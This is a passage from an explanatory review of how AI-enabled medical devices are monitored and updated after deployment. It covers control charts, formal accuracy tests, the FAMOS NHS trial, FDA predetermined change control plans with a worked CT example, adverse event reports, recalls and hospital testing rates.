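In 12 simulated settings, a chart that ignored treatment was sometimes the fastest to raise an alarm and sometimes among the slowest. It was fast when performance fell for all patients, because treatment had already pushed it toward an alarm. Randomizing treatment sped up detection in some settings and slowed it in others. The most consistently sensitive method checked whether the predicted risks were too extreme for patients who received the same treatment. It needs no weights, but it can raise an alarm about a tiny group of patients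 or about a fault the model had from the start.

Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, take a simpler approach, monitoring only untreated patients but comparing each patient's outcome with the predicted risk. In the example above, predicted risks of 50% for the first group and 25% for the second would match the outcomes in both (3 of 6 and 5 of 20). The approach works if doctors' decisions depend only on the prediction and other recorded facts. It can also work if doctors use unrecorded information, as long as the resulting bias stays constant, because a constant bias does not hide a change.

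Researchers tested a chart-based monitoring method on past records of 2,434 surgical patients, using a model that predicted nausea and vomiting after anesthesia. The chart began in December 2019 and raised an alarm in late 2020, and its shape suggested that the model's performance had started to change in May 2020. The hospital had changed its use of anti-nausea drugs, and the pandemic had changed who had surgery, so the alarm alone could not identify the cause. The alarm may also have been false, since the researchers had accepted a 20% chance of a false alarm.

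In their simulations, too much trust in the program could delay detection. If doctors treated almost everyone with a predicted risk above 50%, few high-risk patients went untreated, so the chart had little information about a fall in performance that occurred mainly in high-risk patients. *When Predictions Shape Reality* notes that methods of this kind must have data from which the model's causal effect can be worked out. Data from a hospital where doctors always follow the program do not meet this condition.

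### Repeated tests and false alarms

A test with a 5% false alarm rate is reasonable if a hospital runs it once. If the hospital runs it on new patients every month, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. Monitoring ten programs this way would produce about six false alarms a year. Staff who investigate several of these and find nothing may stop taking alarms seriously.

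One solution is to set a false alarm rate for the whole monitoring period and divide it among the tests. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues do this with a limit that changes over time. They simulate many series of outcomes in which the model has not changed, then set the limit at each point so that only the planned share of simulated charts has crossed it by then. This slows the response, because it takes more evidence to cross a stricter limit.

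Staff can also respond to alarms in proportion to the evidence. An alarm about inputs might lead them to check the data feed that day, and they would ask for an expert review only if they couldn't explain the alarm. A fall in measured sensitivity could justify turning the program off while they investigate. Frequent false alarms are then tolerable if they trigger only checks that take little work.

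### The case for formal tests

Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, argue that current monitoring is too informal. They cite a review in which only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the FDA had a plan for surveillance after deployment. Clinicians often check average accuracy by hand at irregular intervals, so a decline may harm patients before anyone notices it. Dolin and colleagues want manufacturers and hospitals to use tests with known error rates and to get as much information as possible from each label.

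One proposed method uses a sequence of tests. The first checks for a change in the data. If it finds one, a second test checks whether accuracy has fallen from its level before deployment by more than an acceptable margin. If so, a further analysis checks which patients are most affected. A separate test can check whether accuracy is below a fixed minimum.

The strongest argument for formal tests is that they require people to decide in advance what drop in performance is unacceptable, what false alarm rate to accept and how many labels the test needs. An informal review leaves these decisions open, so a manufacturer could explain away almost any result. Formal tests also leave a record that a regulator can check.

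Testing the input data first can reduce the number of labels needed, but it can also miss declines. If the first test detects 80% of harmful changes and the second detects 80% of those that reach it, the sequence detects only 64%. Some declines happen without any change in the inputs, as when a new guideline redefines a disease. Dolin and colleagues include a test for changes in the relation between inputs and outcomes, but that test needs labels. A hospital could reduce the risk of missing declines by reviewing a small random sample on a fixed schedule, whatever the first test finds.

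The proposed tests also assume that accuracy is still acceptable, and raise an alarm only if the data contradict this. With few labels, they will usually raise no alarm. For example, with 20 confirmed positives, a test that raises an alarm at five or more misses has a false alarm rate of about 4%, but if a program's sensitivity had fallen to 80%, the test would miss the decline 63% of the time. A manufacturer could therefore collect very little data and report that it had found no significant decline.

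For a dangerous device, it would be safer to reverse the assumption and require evidence that sensitivity is still above 80%. If the true sensitivity is 90%, a test at the 5% significance level with 80% power needs about 83 positive cases. The original test needs a similar number, but under the reversed test, too little data would count against the device instead of in its favor.

Dolin and colleagues consider three alternatives. Models that keep learning could adapt to change, but they need frequent labels and make it hard to know which version a hospital is using. Bayesian methods can estimate when a change occurred, but they depend on prior assumptions that are rarely reliable in medicine. Conformal methods, which track how unusual each new case is, assume that the order of patients does not matter, which is false when patients at one site resemble each other. The same objection applies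 to Dolin and colleagues' own tests, which make the stronger assumption that patients within each period are independent.

They also acknowledge that their framework does not cover generative AI. Nor does it deal fully with cause and effect, so a successful warning system could fail their accuracy test. They list the shortage of labels as another open problem. Their case for setting error rates and margins in advance is convincing, but a test's stated error rate is correct only if the labels are correct and the test's assumptions hold.

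### A federated monitoring trial in the NHS

*Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues, 2026) describes a system meant to monitor AI without any reference standard. The system comes from Newton's Tree, the company behind the AI Airlock project on monitoring, and some of the researchers work there. The system is federated, meaning each hospital analyzes its own patients' data and shares only summary results. The team installed it at two NHS trusts and ran two commercial chest X-ray programs on past images, 898 at one site and 564 at the other. Results reached the system's dashboard in an average of 20 seconds.

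FAMOS monitored the images, the programs' outputs and how often human readers agreed with the programs. To check the images, it reduced each one to 27 summary measures and calculated how far it was from the average. At the first site it marked 78 of the 898 images as unusual. Most had a visible cause, such as poor positioning (43 images), an implant or medical device (16) or an artifact (12). These causes are useful to know, but the count of 78 is not evidence of drift, because the researchers had set the cutoff for distance so that it would mark slightly less than 10% of images in any case.

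The team made CUSUM charts of how often each program reported each finding. Since older patients have more abnormalities, a statistical model first estimated the expected rate from each patient's age and sex. The charts were designed to detect a doubling or halving of the odds that a program would report a finding. The team simulated 5,000 series with no change to set limits that gave each chart a false alarm rate of about 5%.

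Four charts raised an alarm. One program reported more upper airspace opacities than expected, fewer calcified aortas and fewer unfolded aortas. The other reported more masses in the center of the chest. The researchers did not correct for the number of charts, and say some of these alarms may be due to chance. If they had monitored 20 findings for both increases and decreases, for example, they would have expected two false alarms from the 40 charts.

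To study the readers, the team asked four people at each site to accept or reject a program's output on 180 X-rays, in ten sessions over three months. At the first site, agreement with the program started at about 72% and showed no trend. At the second, the odds of agreement rose by about 8% per session (p = 0.020), so agreement increased from roughly 70% to 83% over the ten sessions. No reader's chart crossed its limit. The rise may mean that readers became too trusting, or that they learned correctly when the program was reliable. The team could not tell which, because the study did not include the right answers.

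The readers also differed between sites. Those at the first were mostly experienced radiographers with time set aside for the work, while those at the second were trainee radiologists who fitted it around their clinical duties. With four readers at each site, the study could not separate the effects of experience, workload and chance.

FAMOS deleted its raw monitoring data after 30 days, and the team did not extract the second site's data in time, so the results for images and outputs come from one hospital trust. In routine use, a hospital investigating a decline that began three months earlier would no longer have the raw data from when it began.

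FAMOS showed that two hospital trusts can run one monitoring system on products from different companies without sharing patients' images. It did not show that the system would detect a loss of accuracy, because the researchers neither measured accuracy nor introduced a known fault. They could test this by running the programs on images with a deliberate fault, such as the wrong file format. Experts could then read a random sample to measure how many findings the programs missed before the system raised an alarm.

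## Changes authorized in advance

When monitoring shows that a device has become less accurate, the manufacturer may be able to restore its accuracy by retraining the model on newer data. But the retrained model will produce different results for some patients than the version the FDA authorized. Such a change normally requires a new submission, and for a device with a PMA even a smaller effect on safety or effectiveness can require one. While the manufacturer prepares the submission and the FDA reviews it, hospitals have to use the less accurate version or do without the device. A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) can remove this wait, because the FDA reviews the planned changes, and the tests they must pass, when it first authorizes the device.

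### The legal basis

Congress gave these plans a statutory basis in December 2022 by adding section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. A manufacturer does not need a new 510(k) or a PMA supplement for a change consistent with a plan the FDA has cleared or approved. The FDA can require the plan to include performance requirements, labeling, and notification if the device does not work as intended. The agency can also authorize a plan through a De Novo request and expects to write special controls for such devices.

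In August 2025, the FDA reissued its December 2024 guidance on predetermined change control plans for AI. The guidance still recommends that a plan describe the changes, the methods for making and testing them, and their likely effects. The August version includes a flowchart for deciding when a change still needs a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025). The FDA's guidance on plans for other devices was still a draft in September 2026, according to Medmarc's *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026).

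A PCCP is optional, but a manufacturer that makes changes under one must follow it. If the manufacturer releases a significant change without following the plan or getting a new authorization, the device is generally adulterated and misbranded under the Act, and the FDA can go to court to seize it or stop its sale. A manufacturer that cannot resolve faults the FDA finds in a proposed plan can withdraw the plan and still get the device authorized.

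### What a plan contains

The first part, the description of modifications, lists each planned change and the reason for it. The FDA recommends including only a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. These changes may improve accuracy through retraining, add compatible equipment or inputs, or adapt the device to a group of patients within its authorized population. The manufacturer should state how often it expects to update the device and whether every hospital will get the same version.

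The second part, the modification protocol, explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release the update. It includes the acceptance criteria the new version must meet before release. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum's *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026) says these criteria should be quantitative, statistically sound, appropriate to the risk and clinically meaningful.

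The third part, the impact assessment, weighs the benefits and risks of each change and of all of them together. For example, one change might raise sensitivity and another might let the program accept noisier images. Each could be safe alone, but together they might cause too many false alarms.

### What a plan cannot cover

Every change must keep the device within its intended use. In general, it must also stay within the indications for use, which specify the condition and patients the device is for. The FDA illustrates the limits with hypothetical devices:

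| Device | Change its plan allows | Change that needs a new submission |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor that detects when a patient becomes unstable | Retraining to reduce false alarms | Predicting instability before it starts |
| Skin lesion software for primary care | Use on phones whose cameras meet a set specification | Use with a thermal camera, or directly by patients |
| Software that checks feeding tubes on chest X-rays | Retraining to find more misplaced tubes | Detecting collapsed lungs |
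| Software that recommends ventilator settings | Retraining for patients with a particular condition | The same retraining, tested against a different reference standard |

The ventilator example shows why a PCCP cannot fix every kind of drift. If a new guideline redefines a disease, the manufacturer may need a new reference standard to retrain its model, and the old plan would not cover this. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, a 2026 paper on European law, points out that manufacturers of innovative devices often cannot anticipate the changes they will need. Anticipating them is even harder if the device relies on a language model that another company updates.

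### From an alarm to an update

Suppose the FDA authorized version 2.1 of the program that finds bleeding on head CT scans, along with a plan for retraining it. The plan allows retraining on various images, including those from new scanners that meet a set specification. A control chart then raises an alarm, and an expert review finds that the program's sensitivity has fallen from its original 90% to 80%. The program still finds 90% of bleeds on older scanners but only 70% on a new scanner model, and half of the scans that show bleeding now come from that model.

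The manufacturer first checks for a fault in how images reach the program, because correcting a file format is easier than retraining. It finds none. Hospitals switch the program to silent mode on the new scanners while the manufacturer works on an update.

The manufacturer collects scans from 12 hospitals, using eight for training and the other four for testing. Experts determine which scans show bleeding, by the method in the plan. The developers cannot see the test set, which has 500 scans with bleeding, half from each kind of scanner, and 1,000 without. The plan sets three criteria:

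- The 95% confidence interval for overall sensitivity must be entirely above 85%.
- The 95% confidence interval for the change in specificity must rule out a fall of more than 2 percentage points.
- On each kind of scanner, the interval for the change in sensitivity must rule out a fall of more than 5 points.

The table compares version 2.1 with two possible results of retraining.

| | Version 2.1 | A model that passes | A model that fails |
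|---|---|---|---|
| Bleeds found on older scanners | 225 of 250 (90%) | 228 of 250 (91%) | 205 of 250 (82%) |
| Bleeds found on new scanners | 175 of 250 (70%) | 227 of 250 (91%) | 240 of 250 (96%) |
| All bleeds found | 400 of 500 (80%) | 455 of 500 (91%) | 445 of 500 (89%) |
| Specificity | 95% | 94.5% | 94.5% |

In the passing case, the interval for overall sensitivity is about 88% to 93%. Because both versions read the same scans, the manufacturer can compare them by counting only the scans on which they disagree. Suppose that on older scanners the new model finds seven bleeds that version 2.1 missed and misses four that version 2.1 found. The net gain is 3 of 250, or 1.2 points, with an interval from −1.4 to 3.8. If the new model also adds 15 false alarms and removes 10, specificity falls by 0.5 points, with an interval from −1.5 to 0.5. The improvement on new scanners is large, so the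 model meets all three criteria.

The manufacturer can now release it as version 2.2 without a new submission. The manufacturer updates the label with the current accuracy and the supporting data, and tells hospitals what changed. A hospital with 500 scans a week, 20 of them with bleeding, should expect about 45 flags a week instead of 40. Section 515C does not remove the separate duty to report a correction that reduces a risk to health, so the manufacturer may still have to notify the FDA.

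The FDA also suggests considering a plan for rolling back to the previous version. The manufacturer might roll back version 2.2 at any hospital where it flags more than 8% of scans without bleeding. But version 2.1 missed 30% of bleeds on the new scanners, so the hospital would also have to return the program to silent mode on those scanners.

### When the criteria are not met

The failing model in the table raises overall sensitivity from 80% to 89%, with an interval of about 86% to 91%, so it meets the first criterion. But sensitivity on older scanners falls by 8 points, so the manufacturer cannot release the model under the plan. A hospital with only older scanners would be worse off using it.

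The FDA recommends that the protocol require the manufacturer to record such a failure and not make the change. The manufacturer can repeat the test if it finds a cause unrelated to the plan, such as a computer fault that corrupted the test images. It cannot decide afterwards that a fall of 8 points is acceptable, because changing the criterion would normally require a new submission.

The failing model might still be useful on new scanners, where it finds 96% of bleeds. To release it only for those scanners, the manufacturer would need a plan that already allowed different versions for different equipment and set criteria for each. Without such a plan, the manufacturer could ask the FDA to authorize that use separately.

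### An update to Fibresolve

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes an update made under a PCCP. IMVARIA's Fibresolve analyzes chest CT scans to help diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The FDA authorized the first version in 2024. The second version adds the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity, a measure of how much air the patient can breathe out. If any of these is missing, the software uses the first version.

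The researchers, some of whom work for IMVARIA, ran both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. The plan required the new version to meet the original device's targets of sensitivity above 30% and specificity above 80%. The new version also had to be no more than 10 percentage points worse than the old one on either measure, allowing for chance.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
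|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 41.0% | 44.6% | +3.6 points (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Specificity | 86.6% | 88.0% | +1.4 points (−0.5 to +3.7) |

Version 2 passed. It correctly identified three more patients with the disease and gave three fewer false alarms, but these differences are too small to establish that it is more accurate. The 10-point margin was also wide for software that finds only 41% of cases, since a fall that large would mean missing about a quarter of the cases it finds. Among patients whose lung capacity was above 75% of the predicted value, both versions found only 11.8% of cases, so the extra inputs did not help detect mild disease.

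These 300 patients had already provided the evidence for version 1, and their records date from 2005 to 2018. Reusing their records made the two versions easy to compare, but good results on them cannot show whether either version is still accurate for patients today. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues acknowledge that their study is not a new external validation.

### Monitoring plans and continuous learning

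A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) does not replace a performance monitoring plan. Without monitoring, a manufacturer may not know that its model needs retraining. If monitoring shows that a CT program misses bleeds on new scanners, a manufacturer without a PCCP may need a new submission to release a retrained model. The two plans overlap, because the FDA expects manufacturers to monitor the updates they release under a PCCP, and the PCCP can specify a level of drift that triggers retraining.

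A device can have a PCCP without learning continuously. The CT program in the example stays locked between releases, and its manufacturer tests each new version before hospitals get it. *Predetermined Change Control Plans*, a 2025 paper on the principles behind these plans, describes AI models as evolving when exposed to new data, but this is true only of models designed to learn during use.

The FDA will consider plans for models that update themselves automatically, and advises manufacturers to limit how far these models can change. Testing the updates is harder to plan. If a sepsis model updated itself every night at 200 hospitals, few hospitals would have enough new cases to test it before morning.

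### How many devices have a plan

Of the 168 AI devices the FDA authorized in 2024, 28 (16.7%) had a PCCP, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*. Fifteen were in radiology, four in neurology and three in anesthesiology. US companies made 17 of the 28. The final guidance came out only that December, so plans may have become more common since. The count does not show how many manufacturers have used their plans. Fibresolve's update added new inputs to a model, and the FDA's examples suggest that other common uses will be retraining models to improve accuracy and supporting more equipment.

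Other regulators are moving in the same direction. The IMDRF document, published in August 2026, covers all medical device software. It is meant to make national approaches more alike but does not bind any country. Australia's regulator has published draft guidance. In the European Union, the AI Act exempts changes from a new conformity assessment if the provider defined them in the first one. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act does not specify how detailed the definition must be. A proposed reform would also add PCCPs to the Medical Device Regulation. At present, the cost and paperwork of a new assessment often lead manufacturers in Europe to sell a model that never changes.

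### The risks of updating

An update can raise average accuracy while making the device worse for some patients, as the failing CT model did. Manufacturers can guard against this by setting separate criteria for the groups most at risk, but small groups give weak evidence. Suppose the old version found 18 of 20 bleeds in patients under 30, and the new one misses two of those 18 and still misses the two that the old one missed. Sensitivity in the group has fallen from 90% to 80%, but an exact test gives a p-value of 0.5, so the fall could easily be due to chance. The manufacturer can collect more cases from that group before release, or release the update and keep checking the group afterwards. Releasing first is hard to defend if a missed diagnosis could be fatal and the old version works well for those patients.

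Better software can also make clinicians less accurate if they have adapted to its old errors. Suppose the old CT program misses 10 of 100 bleeds, all near the base of the skull. Radiologists know this weakness, look there carefully and find nine of the 10. A new version misses only six, but in places where radiologists have learned to trust the program, and they find just two of those. The program's sensitivity has risen from 90% to 94%, but the number of bleeds that both the program and the radiologists miss has risen from one to four. A notice that reports only the higher sensitivity would not reveal this, so the manufacturer should also explain which kinds of error have become more or less common. For a high-risk device, it should test radiologists using the new version before releasing it widely.

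Reusing a test set makes a good result less convincing. Suppose a model passes if it finds at least 90 of 100 bleeds. A model with a true sensitivity of 85% has about a 10% chance of passing by luck. If a company tries ten such models on the same scans and the models' errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 65%. Models trained on similar data make similar errors, so the real chance would be lower, but still above 10%. Developers may also learn which scans are difficult and adjust the model to fit those scans.

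The FDA asks manufacturers who plan to reuse test data how they will prevent this kind of bias. They could limit the number of attempts and have an independent group hold the scans and report only whether a model passed. Adding new patients for each release is safer and also keeps the test set up to date. The old scans are still useful for checking that a new version has not lost any abilities.

Small declines can add up even if every update passes. If each version may be up to 5 percentage points less sensitive than the last, three updates that each lose 4 points would take sensitivity from 90% to 78%. To prevent this, the FDA recommends comparing each new version with the original device as well as with the latest one. Similarly, under Section 515C, a competitor that uses the device as a predicate must compare its own product with the version the FDA authorized, before any changes made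 under the plan.

Hospitals may also run different versions, because some delay an update or the plan allows local versions. Pooled results can then hide a version that performs badly. A patient who moves between hospitals could get different answers from the same scan. Recording the version number with every result lets the manufacturer analyze each version separately and trace errors to the version that produced them. The manufacturer can also set a date for withdrawing old versions, but hospitals need enough time before then to test the new version on their own patients.

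## What postmarket surveillance has found, and who carries it out

A manufacturer can correct a loss of accuracy only after someone notices it. For most AI-enabled devices, the FDA depends on passive surveillance, waiting for manufacturers, hospitals and patients to report problems. Researchers who reviewed those reports and the FDA's recall records found many faulty readings and user errors, but very little that would reveal drift.

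### Adverse event reports

The FDA keeps reports of deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions in a public database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, searched it for reports on 823 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorized from 2010 to 2023. They found 943 reports.

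| Product type | Malfunctions | Injuries | Deaths | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identification of microbes (bioMérieux) | 316 | 3 | 0 | 319 |
| Blood glucose monitoring (Dario) | 231 | 42 | 2 | 275 |
| Analysis of heart arteries (HeartFlow) | 94 | 7 | 0 | 101 |
| 17 other types | 216 | 32 | 0 | 248 |
| All | 857 | 84 | 2 | 943 |

Two product types account for 63% of the reports. Babic and colleagues write that fewer than five devices account for more than 98% of reports, but this does not match their table, in which the four most-reported types account for 82%. A product may have many reports because its maker sells more of it or reports more diligently, so a high count does not show that the product is bad.

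The types with few reports are more revealing. Radiology software that flags urgent scans, including most programs that look for bleeding in the brain, falls mainly under a product code with only two reports in all of MAUDE. In the Stockholm comparison, one FDA-cleared program missed 68 of 176 bleeds on stored scans. Such errors must also happen in practice, but almost none are reported to MAUDE.

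The reports that do arrive are often incomplete. None of the 943 reports gave the location of the event, 32% gave no date, and 30% did not identify the reporter's occupation. For medical devices in general, the last two figures were 22% and 13%. Manufacturers sometimes tried to find out more and failed. In one case, Dario noted that the user had refused to troubleshoot with its staff.

The categories can also mislead. Both people who died had used the Dario monitor, and neither report linked the death to the device. In another case, HeartFlow's analysis gave a patient a negative result, and the patient later developed serious chest pain and needed urgent treatment. The company traced the false negative to a mistake by one of its analysts, not to the software, and filed the event as an injury. Babic and colleagues consider this classification inaccurate, but the reporting rules also cover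 user error, so HeartFlow had good reason to file it. Either way, a researcher who counts injuries cannot tell how many of them the AI caused.

### Why a gradual decline goes unreported

A report concerns one event in one patient, but a loss of accuracy can only be seen across many patients. Babic and colleagues give the example of a device that estimates an 80% chance of disease. If the patient is healthy, the device has not necessarily malfunctioned, because one in five such patients should be healthy. If it gives the same estimate to 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, it is badly calibrated, but no single patient's record shows this. A single record also cannot show that a device works well on average but poorly for one ethnic group.

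Staff also have little reason to report software that is merely unhelpful. If emergency doctors find that a triage program's advice is usually wrong, they may stop reading it. Because nobody is injured, nobody files a report, and the manufacturer may assume the doctors are satisfied. *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases*, the protocol for a systematic review, predicted that reporting would be especially poor for indirect harms. One example would be a patient waiting longer for treatment because of a wrong result.

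Even a rise in reports is hard to interpret, because MAUDE does not record how often people use a device. Suppose 200 hospitals use a program that detects brain bleeds, each sees 20 bleeds a week, and staff report 1% of the bleeds that the program misses. At a sensitivity of 90%, the program misses 400 bleeds a week and staff file four reports. If sensitivity falls to 80%, the number of reports doubles to eight. It would also double if the manufacturer signed up another 200 such hospitals and sensitivity stayed at 90%.

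Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers also send the FDA an update every three months if they have significantly changed the training data or the conditions of use have changed. Manufacturers would check whether similar patients get similar results, and report accuracy for different groups. This would give the FDA information it does not get from reports of individual events. But as the researchers acknowledge, a manufacturer can report only the changes it knows about. A hospital that replaces its scanners, for example, may not tell its software suppliers.

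### Recalls

In a recall, the manufacturer may take a device off the market or correct it where it is, for example with a software patch or new instructions. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) checked 950 AI-enabled devices against the FDA's recall database in November 2024. Sixty of them (6.3%) had been recalled, with 182 recalls in total. The manufacturers attributed 109 of the recalls to diagnostic or measurement errors and 44 to software or equipment that was slow or stopped working.

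Of the 182 recalls, 79 (43%) came within a year of clearance, about twice the share for all 510(k) devices. This figure counts some devices several times. Counting each device once, Lee and colleagues estimated that 3.4% were recalled within one year and 8.2% within five. AI-enabled devices may be recalled less often overall than other devices. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, which covered devices cleared up to July 2023, found that 5.8% had recalls and 5.2% had adverse events, and reports that both rates were lower than those for 510(k) devices without AI.

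Early recalls suggest faults that the manufacturer could have found before sale. Lee and colleagues found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without any reported clinical validation as for those with it (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). The odds were 5.9 times as high for devices from publicly traded companies as for those from private ones. They suggest that investors may push public companies to launch too soon. Public companies may also sell more units, which gives customers more chances to find a fault.

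A June 2026 update weakens the link with clinical validation. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) followed 903 devices until August 2024 and combined MAUDE with safety notices manufacturers had issued in 18 European countries. Forty-three devices had been recalled, half of them within 15 months of authorization.

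| Devices | Number | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical performance study reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| No clinical performance study | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Information on studies missing | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |
| Software only | 664 | 14 (2.1%) |
| Software combined with equipment | 239 | 29 (12.1%) |
| No adverse event report or safety notice found | 826 | 22 (2.7%) |
| Both found | 16 | 8 (50.0%) |

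Devices without a clinical study were recalled three times as often as those with one, but the difference nearly disappeared after adjustment for other characteristics. For a typical device with no safety reports, the estimated chance of a recall within a year was 3.7% with a study and 4.9% without, and the margins of error overlapped almost entirely. Recall was most strongly associated with equipment, as devices that combined software with a machine had more than four times the recall hazard of software alone (95% credible interval 1.9 to 10.7). Lee and colleagues did not adjust for whether a device included a machine, so part of their result may reflect the kind of product that enters the market without a clinical study, such as a scanner with an AI feature.

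Ren and colleagues also found more recalls among devices with reported usage problems, which include cases where people did not use the device as the manufacturer expected. The estimated hazard of recall was 3.3 times as high for these devices, with an interval from just under 1 to 10.7. An earlier study of MAUDE reports from 2015 to 2021, cited by Babic and colleagues, similarly found that user errors and the way people applied AI devices were particularly likely to cause harm. But Ren and colleagues counted usage problems whether they came to light before or after the recall. Manufacturers use European safety notices to announce corrective action, so some notices probably described the same event as the recall and could not have predicted it.

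More worryingly, the table suggests that passive reports may not give early warning. The researchers found no adverse event report or safety notice for 22 of the 43 recalled devices. They matched records by device and manufacturer name, so they may have missed some. Even so, it appears that manufacturers or the FDA often learned of a fault by some other route.

Recalls provide even less information about drift than adverse event reports do. The category of diagnostic or measurement errors combines programs that were wrong from the start with programs that became less accurate. Lee and colleagues also left out software updates that manufacturers did not label as recalls. A company that detects drift, retrains its model and releases the new version under a PCCP might therefore not appear in these data, even though its monitoring worked as intended.

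### The claim that 9% of tools have a surveillance plan

Advocates of better monitoring often cite the 9% figure. Dolin and colleagues credit it to a review but do not explain which documents the review covered or what counted as a plan. Without those details, readers cannot tell from the figure how many manufacturers monitor their devices.

Counts of this kind usually rely on the public summaries that accompany FDA decisions, as Lee and colleagues did when classifying clinical validation. A 510(k) summary mainly explains why a device is substantially equivalent to its predicate. A monitoring plan normally belongs to the manufacturer's quality system, which is not public, so a plan may exist even if the summary omits it. The special controls require Bayesian Health to have one for its sepsis device, whether or not the summary mentions it. Counts can also overstate monitoring, because a company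 can describe a plan in its application and then do very little.

If the 9% does come from public summaries, it is good evidence that hospitals can rarely see a manufacturer's plan before they buy. It would not support the claim that 91% of devices go unmonitored, and it would not cover the checks that hospitals make themselves.

### What hospitals check

According to ASTP, the federal office for health information technology, 71% of hospitals used predictive AI connected to electronic health records in 2024, up from 66% in 2023. These are the best figures on hospitals, and they come from the American Hospital Association's survey on information technology. They cover AI ranging from models that estimate a patient's risk of deterioration to models for billing and scheduling, many of which are not FDA-authorized devices.

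Estimates of how many of these hospitals test their models differ by more than ten percentage points, even for the same year.

| Hospitals using predictive AI that checked it for | 2023, all or most models | 2024, all or most models | 2024, ASTP's figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 62.6% | 70.7% | 82% |
| Bias | 45% | 56.9% | 74% |
| Performance after launch | – | 58.1% | 79% |

The lower figures come from *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems*, and Healthcare Dive reported the higher ones. They probably differ because they count partial testing differently. According to *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, the survey asks what proportion of its models a hospital has evaluated with its own data. A hospital that monitors two of its ten models would not count in the stricter, lower figures but could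 well count in ASTP's. The stricter figures are more useful for patients because patients do not choose which of a hospital's models is used on them.

An earlier analysis of the 2023 survey, published in *Health Affairs*, found almost the same rates for that year. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reported that 61% of hospitals with predictive models had tested them locally for accuracy and 44% for bias. Hospitals that used models to predict risks for inpatients were more likely to test them than those that used them for purposes such as outpatient follow-up. MedTech Dive reported that the researchers called for more hospitals to check models on their own data.

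Hospitals with fewer resources use less AI and test less of what they use. In 2024, half of critical access hospitals, which are small and remote, used predictive AI, compared with 80% of others. Among rural hospitals, 56% used it, compared with 81% of urban ones. *Predictive AI Adoption Climbs as Hospitals Tighten Governance* reports that local testing for accuracy and bias was more common among medium and large hospitals, urban hospitals, members of larger systems, and customers of the leading records vendor. Small rural hospitals are therefore the most likely to rely on the vendor's own figures, although their patients may differ most from those at the large centers where developers tend to get their data.

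All these results come from one staff member's answers at each hospital. The survey has no question about how a hospital tested a model, so a hospital that checked the number of alerts once could give the same answer as one that had experts review thousands of cases. Its questions on local testing cover only predictive AI. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* reports that generative AI had become more common than predictive AI in the 2025 survey, to which 2,351 acute care hospitals responded.

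### Manufacturer or hospital

Neither manufacturers nor hospitals monitor devices well alone, because each has only part of the data. A manufacturer can collect its program's outputs from every customer, if their contracts allow it. It can then see that the program flags fewer scans from one brand of scanner, but it usually doesn't know which of the patients scanned had a bleed. A hospital has the final diagnoses in its records, but only for its own patients.

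Suppose the program for brain bleeds misses 8 of the 40 bleeds at one hospital. If its true sensitivity is still 90%, a result at least this bad has about a 4% chance. The hospital might reasonably conclude that something has gone wrong, although if 50 hospitals each check 40 bleeds at that sensitivity, about two of them will get such a result by chance. The manufacturer could use the figures from all 50 to see whether the hospital was probably unlucky, whether every hospital with the same scanner had the problem, or whether sensitivity had fallen everywhere.

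The argument for making manufacturers responsible is that they know how the model works, can repair it, and can spread the cost of monitoring over all their customers. But a manufacturer that finds a decline in the model's performance may have to report it, pay for a new version and explain the problem to customers, which gives it a reason not to look too closely. Hospitals have less of this conflict of interest, and they can see whether staff ignore the output or trust it too much. However, a hospital that pays for expert reviews produces knowledge that mostly benefits others, and small hospitals cannot afford many.

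Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues propose that developers track drift and system stability, while hospitals check that the product is safe in their workflow. They compare this to the routine quality control of imaging equipment, and do not think that user complaints and serious incidents are enough for monitoring generative AI. Developers would still need patients' outcomes from hospitals, and Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that isolated data stores, privacy and technical barriers may get in the way. A contract between the two would have to specify which confirmed diagnoses the hospital will send, how often, and what the developer will send back.

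Someone also needs the authority to act on the results, and Marcus Schabacker, head of ECRI, a nonprofit that evaluates medical technology, advises hospitals to decide who that is before they introduce a tool. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA to track how AI* (2026) describes three separate decisions: overriding the device for one patient, suspending it across a unit, and bringing it back into use. Schabacker also doubts that human review offers much protection if nobody checks it. If a radiologist only glances at an X-ray that AI has already interpreted, the hospital does not know how many of the AI's errors the radiologist would catch.

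### Registries and shared reporting

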